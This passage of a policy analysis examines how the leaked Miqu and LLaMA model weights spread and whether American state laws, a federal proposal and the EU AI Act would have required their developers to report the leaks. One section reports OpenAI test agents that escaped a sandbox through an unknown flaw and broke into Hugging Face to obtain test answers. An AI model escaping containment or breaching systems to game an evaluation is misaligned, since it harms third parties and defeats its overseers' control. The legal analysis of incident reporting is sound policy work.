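| Largest file (q5_K_M) | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| Any 16-bit version | about 138 GB | 16 |

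The smallest file could run on much cheaper equipment than a 16-bit version, with some loss of quality. In *Llama 2 70B GPTQ*, TheBloke offered quantized copies of Miqu's base model with the same trade-off, and warned that the most compact 3-bit version might have lower quality than another 3-bit version that needed more memory.

Quantizing a model means rounding its weights. Suppose that a group of weights lies between −0.16 and 0.15. Five bits can distinguish 32 values, enough to store each weight to the nearest hundredth, so 0.1374 and 0.1431 are both stored as 0.14. Converting the file back to 16 bits makes room for more digits, but both weights become 0.1400 because the file no longer contains anything that distinguishes them. Real formats use better-chosen steps for each small block of weights, but they lose information in the same way. The 138-gigabyte result therefore contains no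 more information about Mistral's original than the 48.8-gigabyte file it came from.

A user called 152334H made such a conversion from the largest file. *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), its listing on a commercial hosting service, dates it to January 30, the day before Mensch's confirmation. The same user's *miqu-1-70b-exl2*, in another format, has the same date. *miqu-1-70b-sf* describes the conversion as correcting errors in someone else's earlier version, so it was not the first attempt. When 152334H gave the converted and quantized models the same request, their answers began with the same words and then diverged. Labonne called the conversion a good "unquantized version", which is true of the file's format but could mislead someone into thinking that the original weights had leaked, when as far as anyone knows only quantized copies did.

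Most software for further training or combining models expects 16-bit weights, so 152334H's converted copy became the starting point for other people's modifications. The conversion also changed the files' bytes, so a checksum could not match the copy to the leaked files. Presser could match the leaked LLaMA files to Meta's automatically, but recognizing a converted Miqu requires a fingerprint, a pattern in the weights or outputs that survives conversion. It is not publicly known whether Mistral's watermark survived.

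### Merges and fine-tunes

The first well-known derivative, *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), appeared on the day of the confirmation. Two developers, Undi and IkariDev, made it as a quick experiment to see how well Miqu responded to further training. A user of the hosting service Replicate then put a quantized copy online as spuuntries's *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*. By September 2024, people had run it there about 14,100 times without needing to download anything or own suitable hardware. The developers' own page, NeverSleep's *MiquMaid-v1-70B*, was still up in June 2026.

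Other people built larger models out of Miqu without training them. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Miqu has 80. wolfram made the 103-billion-parameter *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* by stacking Miqu's first 40 layers, then layers 21 to 60, then the last 40, for a total of 120. wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF* alternates groups of layers from Miqu with groups from another model derived from Llama 2, and 76 of its 137 layers came from Miqu. A rule that covers leaked weights would have to specify whether it applies to a model when slightly more than half of its layers were leaked.

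152334H's page listed 102 derivatives by April 23, 2025: 50 merges, 25 further-trained versions, 14 new quantizations and 13 adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change a model's behavior. This count includes only derivatives that their makers published on Hugging Face and that named 152334H's copy as their source. dranger003, for example, quantized the converted copy again, so Mistral's weights had been rounded, expanded and then rounded a second time.

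152334H had attached a license that forbade merging, but it had little effect, given the 50 merges. Someone who had converted a leaked model probably could not grant or withhold that permission anyway. Several people who made merges were open about the model's origin. wolfram labeled miquliz as based on a leaked asset with no license, to be used at one's own risk, and argued elsewhere that nobody can hold copyright in machine-produced weights. *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024), a merge from March 2024, still described its base as a leaked Mistral model. Others cared more about the rules and asked miqudev which license applied. One pointed out that without a license they could not use the model legally.

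VentureBeat had called the prospect of an open model in GPT-4's class a watershed, but people moved on to better models. Within two years hardly anyone was downloading Miqu, though nobody had withdrawn it. In August 2026, wolfram's page for the 103-billion-parameter merge showed 28 downloads in a month and directed readers to Mistral's newer official models. On the harder tests that Hugging Face later adopted for its leaderboard, 152334H's copy averaged only 28.8 out of 100, with 10.8 on difficult competition mathematics.

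### Miqu's training compute

Miqu's training compute has two parts, Meta's training of Llama 2 and Mistral's retraining. Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, a number that a commenter repeats in the Hacker News thread *Llama 3 8B is almost as good as Wizard 2 8x22B*. The formula used for LLaMA gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

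Mistral has not published how many tokens it added. It is still possible to work out how many it would have needed to reach a given threshold. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the retraining would have had to supply about 9.2 × 10²⁴. Each additional token costs 6 × 70 × 10⁹, or 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so

(10²⁵ − 8.4 × 10²³) ÷ (4.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹³ tokens.

That is about 22 trillion tokens, eleven times what Meta had used for Llama 2 and more than the 15 trillion that the same commenter gives for Llama 3 in 2024. Mistral is unlikely to have used that much data for a stopgap model. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 236 trillion tokens.

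The dates support the same conclusion. Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, and Mistral finished its main training 71 days later. Performing 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time would have required nearly 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors running continuously, assuming they achieved 40 percent of their rated speed. Mistral was about five months old at the time. Mensch said it began training only once it had access to its whole cluster, so the training probably took less than 71 days and would have required even more processors.

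Miqu was therefore almost certainly below 10²⁵ FLOP, though its exact total is unknown. It could easily have passed 10²⁴, which would have taken only about 380 billion extra tokens. A rule would also have to specify whose compute counts. If it counted only the compute Mistral used, it would exclude Meta's 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and only Mistral knows the remaining amount.

### Who would have had to report

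Four organizations had some connection with the leaked file. No notification rule of the kind considered here applied to any of them, so the question is which one such a rule would most sensibly have covered.

| Organization | Country | What it could have reported | What it probably did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | That the model was genuine, how it was trained and who had copies | What had happened inside the customer's systems |
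| The customer | Not public | Which employee took the file, when and how | How the model was trained and what it could do |
| Hugging Face | United States | When miqudev uploaded the files and how many people downloaded them | That the upload was unauthorized, until someone told it |
| Meta | United States | How it had trained the base model | That this copy existed |

Meta has the weakest connection to the leak. It had published Llama 2 for others to modify, so a leak of someone else's modified version exposed nothing Meta was trying to keep private. Requiring the base model's developer to report such leaks would also be impractical, since Meta had no list of everyone who had retrained Llama 2. Meta could have helped only with the compute estimate, and it had already published the numbers for that.

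Hugging Face was in a better position than the other three to see how quickly the files were spreading. But sites like it receive uploads from anonymous accounts all the time, and the missing license did not prove that miqudev lacked permission. Mistral's habit of unexplained releases made the case even less clear. A fair duty on a host would start when it received a credible notice. The user report that linked to Mensch's post would probably qualify, but Mistral already knew about the leak by then.

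The main duty to report such a leak should probably fall on the developer, here Mistral, rather than on its customer. The customer was closest to the leak and might have learned of it before Mistral did, from its own logs or from the employee. But it was badly placed to assess the consequences. A bank or an insurer that has licensed a model may not know how much compute was used to train it, and so could not tell whether the model passed a compute threshold. The customer might also have been a small firm with nobody responsible for such reports. The developer knows what the model is and can compare a suspicious file with its own copy.

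This leaves a gap if the deadline runs from the developer's discovery. Suppose a customer notices on a Monday that an employee has posted the weights, but doesn't tell the developer until Friday. Under a 72-hour deadline, the developer could report the leak the following Monday, a week after the customer noticed it, and still comply. The law could close most of the gap by making developers require immediate notice in every contract under which they share weights. It could also treat the customer's knowledge as the developer's, but that would punish developers for delays they might be unable to detect.

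More recent events suggest that leaks through partners remain a problem. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which it considered capable of dangerous cyberattacks, to selected companies. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, outsiders used it on the day it was announced, with the help of a contractor's credentials. They did not obtain the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that about 40 companies had access to the model and thousands of their staff could probably use it, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Mistral had only a few early customers, yet an employee of one of them leaked Miqu.

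Even if Mistral had a duty to report the leak, the country it had to notify would depend on how the rule assigned jurisdiction. Under a rule based on where the developer is established, Mistral would have notified France. Under one based on where the leak occurred, it would have notified the customer's country, which is not public and could also have been France. Under one based on the host's location, it would have notified the United States, where neither Mistral nor, as far as anyone knows, the leaker was based. Governments would need to agree on a rule in advance, because otherwise each could reasonably assume that another was handling the leak. The developer's country is the easiest to determine on the first day, since it does not depend on finding the leaker.

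## The leaks under American reporting laws and proposals

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, including unauthorized access to model weights, to a state authority: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. None would have required Meta or Mistral to report the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, even if it had been in force at the time. Two facts would each have ruled out a report: both models were too small, and nobody has linked either leak to a death or an injury.

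### Three laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois borrowed much of its wording. New York's legislature had passed a quite different bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a mixture of the two bills, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and that the legislature took up the agreed changes in January. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

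The statutory texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For leaked weights they provide as follows:

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
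| Harm required | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
| Starting event | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
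| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The event that starts New York's 72-hour reporting period changed during the negotiations. Under Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer could delay it by prolonging its investigation. The final text adds an alternative, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but joins the two with "or" and does not specify which governs if they fall on different days. Illinois avoids this problem by using only reasonable belief.

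Incident reporting in Illinois appears to begin when the state's frontier AI safety act takes effect, a year before January 1, 2028, because the section on incident reports has no start date of its own. In the statute, the 2028 date applies to outside audits and to the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists incident reporting among the duties that begin on that date.

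A report can be very short. The developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement. Members of the public can use the same channel, which is sensible because both leaks were so visible to outsiders. The agencies must review developers' reports, but they don't have to review reports from the public.

Officials in California and Illinois may pass a report to their legislature, their governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may send one to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The laws don't otherwise provide for telling other countries about a leak, so those countries would normally have to rely on the federal government to inform them.

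### Which harms count

Commentators describe the weights clause in conflicting ways. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, adds harm from a catastrophic risk to the clause's two harms, death and bodily injury. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to weights as reportable without mentioning harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states the harms correctly but limits the duty to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

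All three laws use the same wording, which covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights of a frontier model "that results in death or bodily injury". The clause names no other harm. The injury condition most naturally applies to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because they share one grammatical object, the weights, and the condition comes after it. If the condition applied only to exfiltration, mere access would be reportable without any injury. The duty to report falls on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, though New York can fine only large ones for failing to report.

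Goodwin's additional harm comes from a separate clause about catastrophic risks that materialize, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This leaves a wide gap, because neither clause would apply if extortionists used a leaked model to do $900 million of damage and injured nobody.

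Each law also requires a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a "critical safety incident" (the laws' term for a reportable event) could soon kill or seriously injure someone. A leak counts as such an incident only after it has hurt someone, so this rule does not require a developer to alert anyone if it expects its leaked model to kill someone soon but the leak has not yet hurt anyone.

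The harm condition also delays the deadline. Suppose that Tern, the invented company whose licensee's student posted a model online, had trained that model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Three months after the leak, someone uses a copy to sabotage a factory, injuring two workers. Two months later, the police find the copy on a seized computer and tell Tern, which had not known that the leak had resulted in injury. The 15 days in California and the 72 hours in the other two states would start then, five months after the student's post.

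### Why both leaks fall outside the laws

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 180 times LLaMA's estimated training compute, and Miqu could have passed it only if Mistral had retrained the model on an implausible amount of text. California deliberately excluded such models. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 describe a need to alert officials to risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature added that models behind the frontier might one day also pose catastrophic risks, which might require new legislation.

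The leaks also fail the harm test, because no death or injury appears in the public record of either one.

Lowering the compute threshold or removing the harm condition would not have been enough on its own to make the leaks reportable. With a threshold of 10²³ operations, both models would have been in scope, but Meta and Mistral would still have had no injury to report. If only the harm condition were removed, the leaks would have been the right kind of event, but the models would have been too small. California's law includes a yearly review that can address only the threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review does not cover the list of reportable incidents. New York has somewhat more freedom, because its new office may consider additional reporting requirements when it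 writes regulations.

Under these laws, a company that retrains someone else's model must count the original training, so Mistral would have had to add Meta's compute to its own for Miqu. But another gap could open if the base model used much more compute. A company might retrain a model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, adding only 10²⁴, and a customer might then leak the result. The leaked model would be above the threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet it, and the company could argue that it used only a fraction. The original developer could reply that the leaked model isn't one of its own. Illinois's shorter definition leaves less room for the company's argument.

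New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Mistral is French and its customer's location is not public, but New Yorkers who ran the leaked file would arguably have brought Miqu within the law, even if Mistral never sought a connection to the state.

### Leaks by people with permission

Even if a legislature had removed both obstacles, the clause would still have to cover a leak by someone entitled to hold the weights. Whoever leaked LLaMA had apparently received a personal download link from Meta, so their access was authorized and downloading the weights was not exfiltration.

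The people who downloaded the torrent had no such permission, and nothing in the clause limits it to access through the developer's own systems. Access was more plainly unauthorized on the night of March 4, when Presser's script let strangers use the leaker's link to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers. The leak would therefore probably have satisfied the clause by that night.

The result for Miqu depends on facts that perhaps only the customer and Mistral know. If the customer let its staff use the model at work but not take it away, the employee exfiltrated the weights from the customer's computers. The clause does not specify whose computers matter. If the customer let staff keep copies wherever they liked, the unauthorized access probably began when strangers downloaded the file.

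The word "transfer" describes these leaks better, but all three laws use it in a different provision. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". A licensed holder who posts a model online makes an unauthorized transfer. The word's absence from the incident clause could count against reading that clause broadly, because a court might infer that the legislature left it out deliberately.

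If the clause did apply, the due dates would depend on when each company discovered its leak, which neither has disclosed. Meta would have discovered the LLaMA leak between the first upload on March 2, 2023, and March 6, by which time it was asking for copies to be taken down. The Miqu leak would have been discovered between the first upload on January 26, 2024, and January 31, when Mensch confirmed it.

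| Deadline | LLaMA report due (2023) | Miqu report due (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | March 5 to March 9 | January 29 to February 3 |
| 15 days (California) | March 17 to March 21 | February 10 to February 15 |

Fifteen days is too long for a weight leak. Under California's deadline, Meta could have waited to report until at least four days after Stanford introduced Alpaca, and Mistral until at least ten days after its chief executive disclosed the leak publicly. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a more useful report, but still not before the weights were copied. On the earliest reading, Meta's report would have been due at about 10:15 a.m. Central time on March 5, six hours after Presser's mirror was complete.

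### Broader definitions that did not survive

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed wider definitions. California's SB 1047 cleared the Assembly on August 28, 2024, and the governor vetoed it on September 29, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, so an incident could qualify before anyone was hurt. The law blog Inside Global Tech lists the events involving weights that could qualify: "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape".

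The RAISE Act as first passed used the same list. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives the condition as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention.

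A list of six terms is more likely to catch a leak by a licensed holder, though some of them fit badly:

| Term | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Doubtful, because Meta had supplied the leaker's copy | Possible, if the employee took the file from the customer |
| Misappropriation | Probable, because the license forbade passing the files on | Probable, because the employee misused an employer's copy |
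| Inadvertent release | Doubtful, because the leaker posted the files deliberately | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Unauthorized access | Yes, by people who used the torrent or the leaker's link | Yes, by people who downloaded the upload |

"Misappropriation" best describes what the leakers did, since in American trade-secret law it includes disclosing a secret that one had a duty to keep. "Inadvertent release" might also apply if a court looked at the leaks from the developers' side, because neither company meant its model to become public, but the phrase more naturally describes an engineer publishing the wrong folder.

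Even so, neither leak would have been reportable. Both texts used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the first RAISE Act also required a computing cost above $100 million. The risk condition would probably have excluded the leaks too, since it is hard to see how the leak of a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 demonstrated an increased risk of a hundred deaths.

New York's change of wording matters a great deal for a much stronger model. If a developer's own tests had shown that its model can help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have evidence of an increased risk as soon as the weights leaked. The first RAISE Act would have required it to notify the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning of the leak, but under the amended act it can wait until the leak has injured someone.

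The older wording had weaknesses too. A developer that tested its model less thoroughly would have had less evidence to report, and the developer would have judged for itself what that evidence demonstrated.

SB 1047 dealt more clearly with derivatives. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a developer had to report incidents affecting a derivative of its model only if it controlled that derivative. Mistral controlled the retrained version of Llama 2 that leaked as Miqu, so Meta would have had no duty to report the leak even if Llama 2 had been large enough to be covered.

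### A 24-hour report to a federal agency

Alejandro Ortega's March 2025 proposal would give providers 24 hours to tell a US agency about any event that weakens their national security case. The proposal has no compute threshold or harm condition, but its scope is limited because a provider would write such a case only for a frontier system it was about to deploy publicly.

Ortega modeled this on other dangerous industries, which are routinely required to report near-misses. American laboratories, for example, must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism covered by its genetic-engineering rules escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Leaked weights are similar because the leak happens before anyone is hurt.

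In early March 2023, LLaMA was arguably a frontier model. Meta's paper described the largest version as competitive with Google's PaLM, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 14. But Meta had given LLaMA only to approved applicants. If that was not public deployment, Meta would not have had to write a national security case, so there would have been no claim for the leak to weaken. If it was, Meta would presumably have argued that vetting kept the weights away from malicious users. The torrent would have refuted that argument, and Meta's report would have been due between March 3 and March 7.

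Miqu falls more clearly outside the proposal. It did not match the most advanced models, since GPT-4 was ten months old and still ahead of it. Mistral had also shared it only with selected customers. If the proposal had applied, the 24-hour reporting period would have ended between January 27 and February 1, 2024, but it is not obvious why a French company would have had to report to an American agency.

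The proposal does not settle how to treat open-weight models, and Ortega suggests that a host might have to notify the agency about them. The same question arises for a leaked model once strangers are running it. In Miqu's case, the duty to notify might have fallen on a service such as Replicate, which offered a derivative to its users.

The agency would have the power to coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause, and order providers across the industry to improve their security. Ortega illustrates this with an invented case in which an attacker uses an AI system to prepare a phishing campaign against an electricity grid. The provider cuts off the attacker and calls the agency six hours after discovering the misuse. The agency warns the grid's operators, and 20 days after the report it examines the complete record of the attacker's requests to find out which safeguard failed.

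Much of this would not work after a leak, because the provider cannot cut off the attacker and has no record of the requests. Investigators could still have demanded Meta's list of download links, which might have identified the leaker quickly. Within days, they could also have asked Meta the questions that two senators were still asking in June. The power to order industry-wide changes might have been even more valuable. After the LLaMA leak, an agency could have required developers to mark each recipient's copy separately, ten months before Miqu leaked, although an American order would not have bound Mistral.

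A provider could reduce the number of incidents it must report by making fewer claims in its case. Ortega therefore suggests that the agency review each case before deployment, so that providers cannot leave out broad claims such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. How much an event must weaken a claim to be reportable remains undecided.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A break-in by AI agents recently tested the state definitions, though nobody leaked any weights. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers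 that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states use the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

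Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of these conditions. The agents may have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. The condition about the evaluation was arguably met, since the evaluation was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in that did limited damage is far less serious than mass injury. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and that even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

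Critics object that the laws require a report only after a developer has established facts that the report is supposed to bring out. A developer may need to investigate before it can decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether an event raised the risk to the public. The weights clause has the same fault, because a developer doesn't have to report a leak until it knows that the leak has injured someone, and the people it would report to could help to find that out.

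Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They argue that a wide trigger is manageable as long as reports stay short, and that legislators could keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. If a quick report would interfere with containing the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. A law based on their proposal would still need careful wording, because "theft" fits an intruder better than it fits the person who leaked LLaMA.

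### For and against waiting for harm

A narrow reporting trigger has practical advantages. Writing a report takes time during an emergency, and an agency that receives too many may miss the serious ones. Even Ortega, whose trigger is broad, wants to avoid slowing the agency down with false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary channels for much the same reason. Death or injury also looks like a more definite test than increased risk, which lawyers could dispute for weeks.

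A harm trigger might still provide a useful warning if the first harm were small. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53's reports as a chance for governments to intervene before incidents escalate into catastrophes. Narrow triggers also have a political advantage. California's governor vetoed the broader SB 1047, and New York dropped its wider definition during negotiations with its governor.

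These arguments are fairly good for AI incidents in general but much weaker for leaked weights, because known leaks of leading models are too rare to flood an agency with reports. A harm test is also less clear than it seems, since confirming a death is far easier than connecting it to one leaked copy. By the time a small harm reveals the danger, the copies may have been circulating for months.

The need for secrecy is a better reason for caution, since a report about a fresh leak could lead more people to the file. The state laws largely address this by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. An early report would therefore have little downside, yet under the present harm condition none is required for the very models that the threshold identifies as important.

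A federal rule could eventually replace the state duties. Each law lets officials designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, which developers could then follow instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. A federal rule that required developers to report leaks before any harm occurred could qualify as stricter.

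Congress had not passed such a law when Pritzker signed SB 315. Capitol News Illinois quoted him complaining that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to act. One earlier bill that Ortega cites, the Secure A.I. Act of 2024, would have created a public database of AI security incidents. Reporting would have been voluntary, so Meta and Mistral could have reported their leaks but would not have had to.

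## The leaks under the European Union's AI rules

The American state laws do not require a report about leaked weights until someone has died or been injured. The European Union's rules are less clear because they consist of both a law and a voluntary code. The AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act gives developers five days to report a serious theft of weights. Neither would almost certainly have covered LLaMA or Miqu, because both models were trained with too little compute.

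### The Act's duty and the Code's deadlines

Article 55 of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models that can do many different tasks. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

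Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The loss of a model's weights is not on the list.

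Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts wrote the one for general-purpose models, which the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes as a voluntary tool. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise an initial report within a period that depends on what their model's involvement led to:

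| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the outcome is enough to start it. The company may report late only in "exceptional circumstances". It reports to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities.

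The initial report includes the incident's dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company may provide the root-cause analysis later and record that it doesn't yet know something. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Resolving an incident means taking corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company could therefore resolve a leak while copies were still circulating.

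### Whether a leak must cause harm first

The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take precedence. On a strict reading, exfiltration would be reportable only if it led to one of the four harms in that definition. A leak that had not yet caused such harm would be a "near miss", which the Code does not require companies to report separately.

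The drafters probably meant something broader, since they named exfiltration as an example of a reportable breach without mentioning any further harm. One could also argue that losing control of weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars is itself serious harm to the developer's property. The European Commission (2025) has not settled the matter in its guidance on serious incidents. Its September 2025 draft covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

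The AI Office might also learn of a harmless leak from an updated risk report. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the Office a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that justification. The Code's examples of what could do so include near misses. As with the national security case in Ortega's proposal, a leak would undermine a justification based on filters that run on the company's own servers. But the company only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time, and then has five business days to share it.

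### What the Commission can enforce

The duty to report has applied since August 2, 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Even if LLaMA and Miqu had been large enough for the duty to apply, their providers would still have some months left.

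The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the reporting duty in Article 55 and the compute threshold unchanged. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can therefore fine a provider that unduly delays reporting, but the code's five-day deadline is not law. Officials would probably still use it as a benchmark.

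This difference would matter for the two companies because in July 2025 Mistral said it would sign the Code and Meta said it would not. A company that hasn't signed still has to report without undue delay, but it can argue about how long that is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared AI companies' safety practices and found no framework for reporting serious incidents published by Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

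### Two models below the threshold

The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest LLaMA model used about one-eighteenth of that, and Miqu was almost certainly below the threshold too. Both exceeded 10²³ FLOP. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally treats language models above that level as general-purpose models. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties but do not have to report serious incidents.

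A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training ends. It can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepted that argument, the provider would not have to report a leak of the model under Article 55.

A smaller model can also fall under the duty if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. LLaMA plausibly met this condition in early March 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release. Its largest version rivaled Google's PaLM, which was itself below the compute threshold. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A test based on capabilities might therefore have covered LLaMA on the day it leaked, but Meta would have had little reason to volunteer the model for it.

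The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, benchmark results and numbers of registered business users and end users. Those user counts would miss most of a leaked model's spread, because nobody has to register to run a copy from a torrent.

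Timing is a bigger problem. Meta announced LLaMA only six days before the first upload, which would have left officials very little time to assess the model and decide whether to designate it. Miqu was not publicly known before it leaked, so the Commission could hardly have designated it beforehand. A designation after the leak could have covered later incidents, but it would have come too late for an early warning about the leak itself.

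The compute threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026. In a statement that Zacherl also reproduces, the chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Raising the threshold would put models like LLaMA and Miqu even further outside the presumption.

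The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the copy held by ETO Agora. Meta could have argued that this exclusion covered LLaMA, which it had licensed only for noncommercial research. The Commission could have replied that Meta also accepted applications from industry laboratories, and that supplying a model free of charge can still be a commercial activity under the Act. Mistral would have had a weaker argument because it gave its model to business customers, but it could still have denied putting the model on the Union's market if all those customers were outside the Union.

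### Approved researchers and customers' employees

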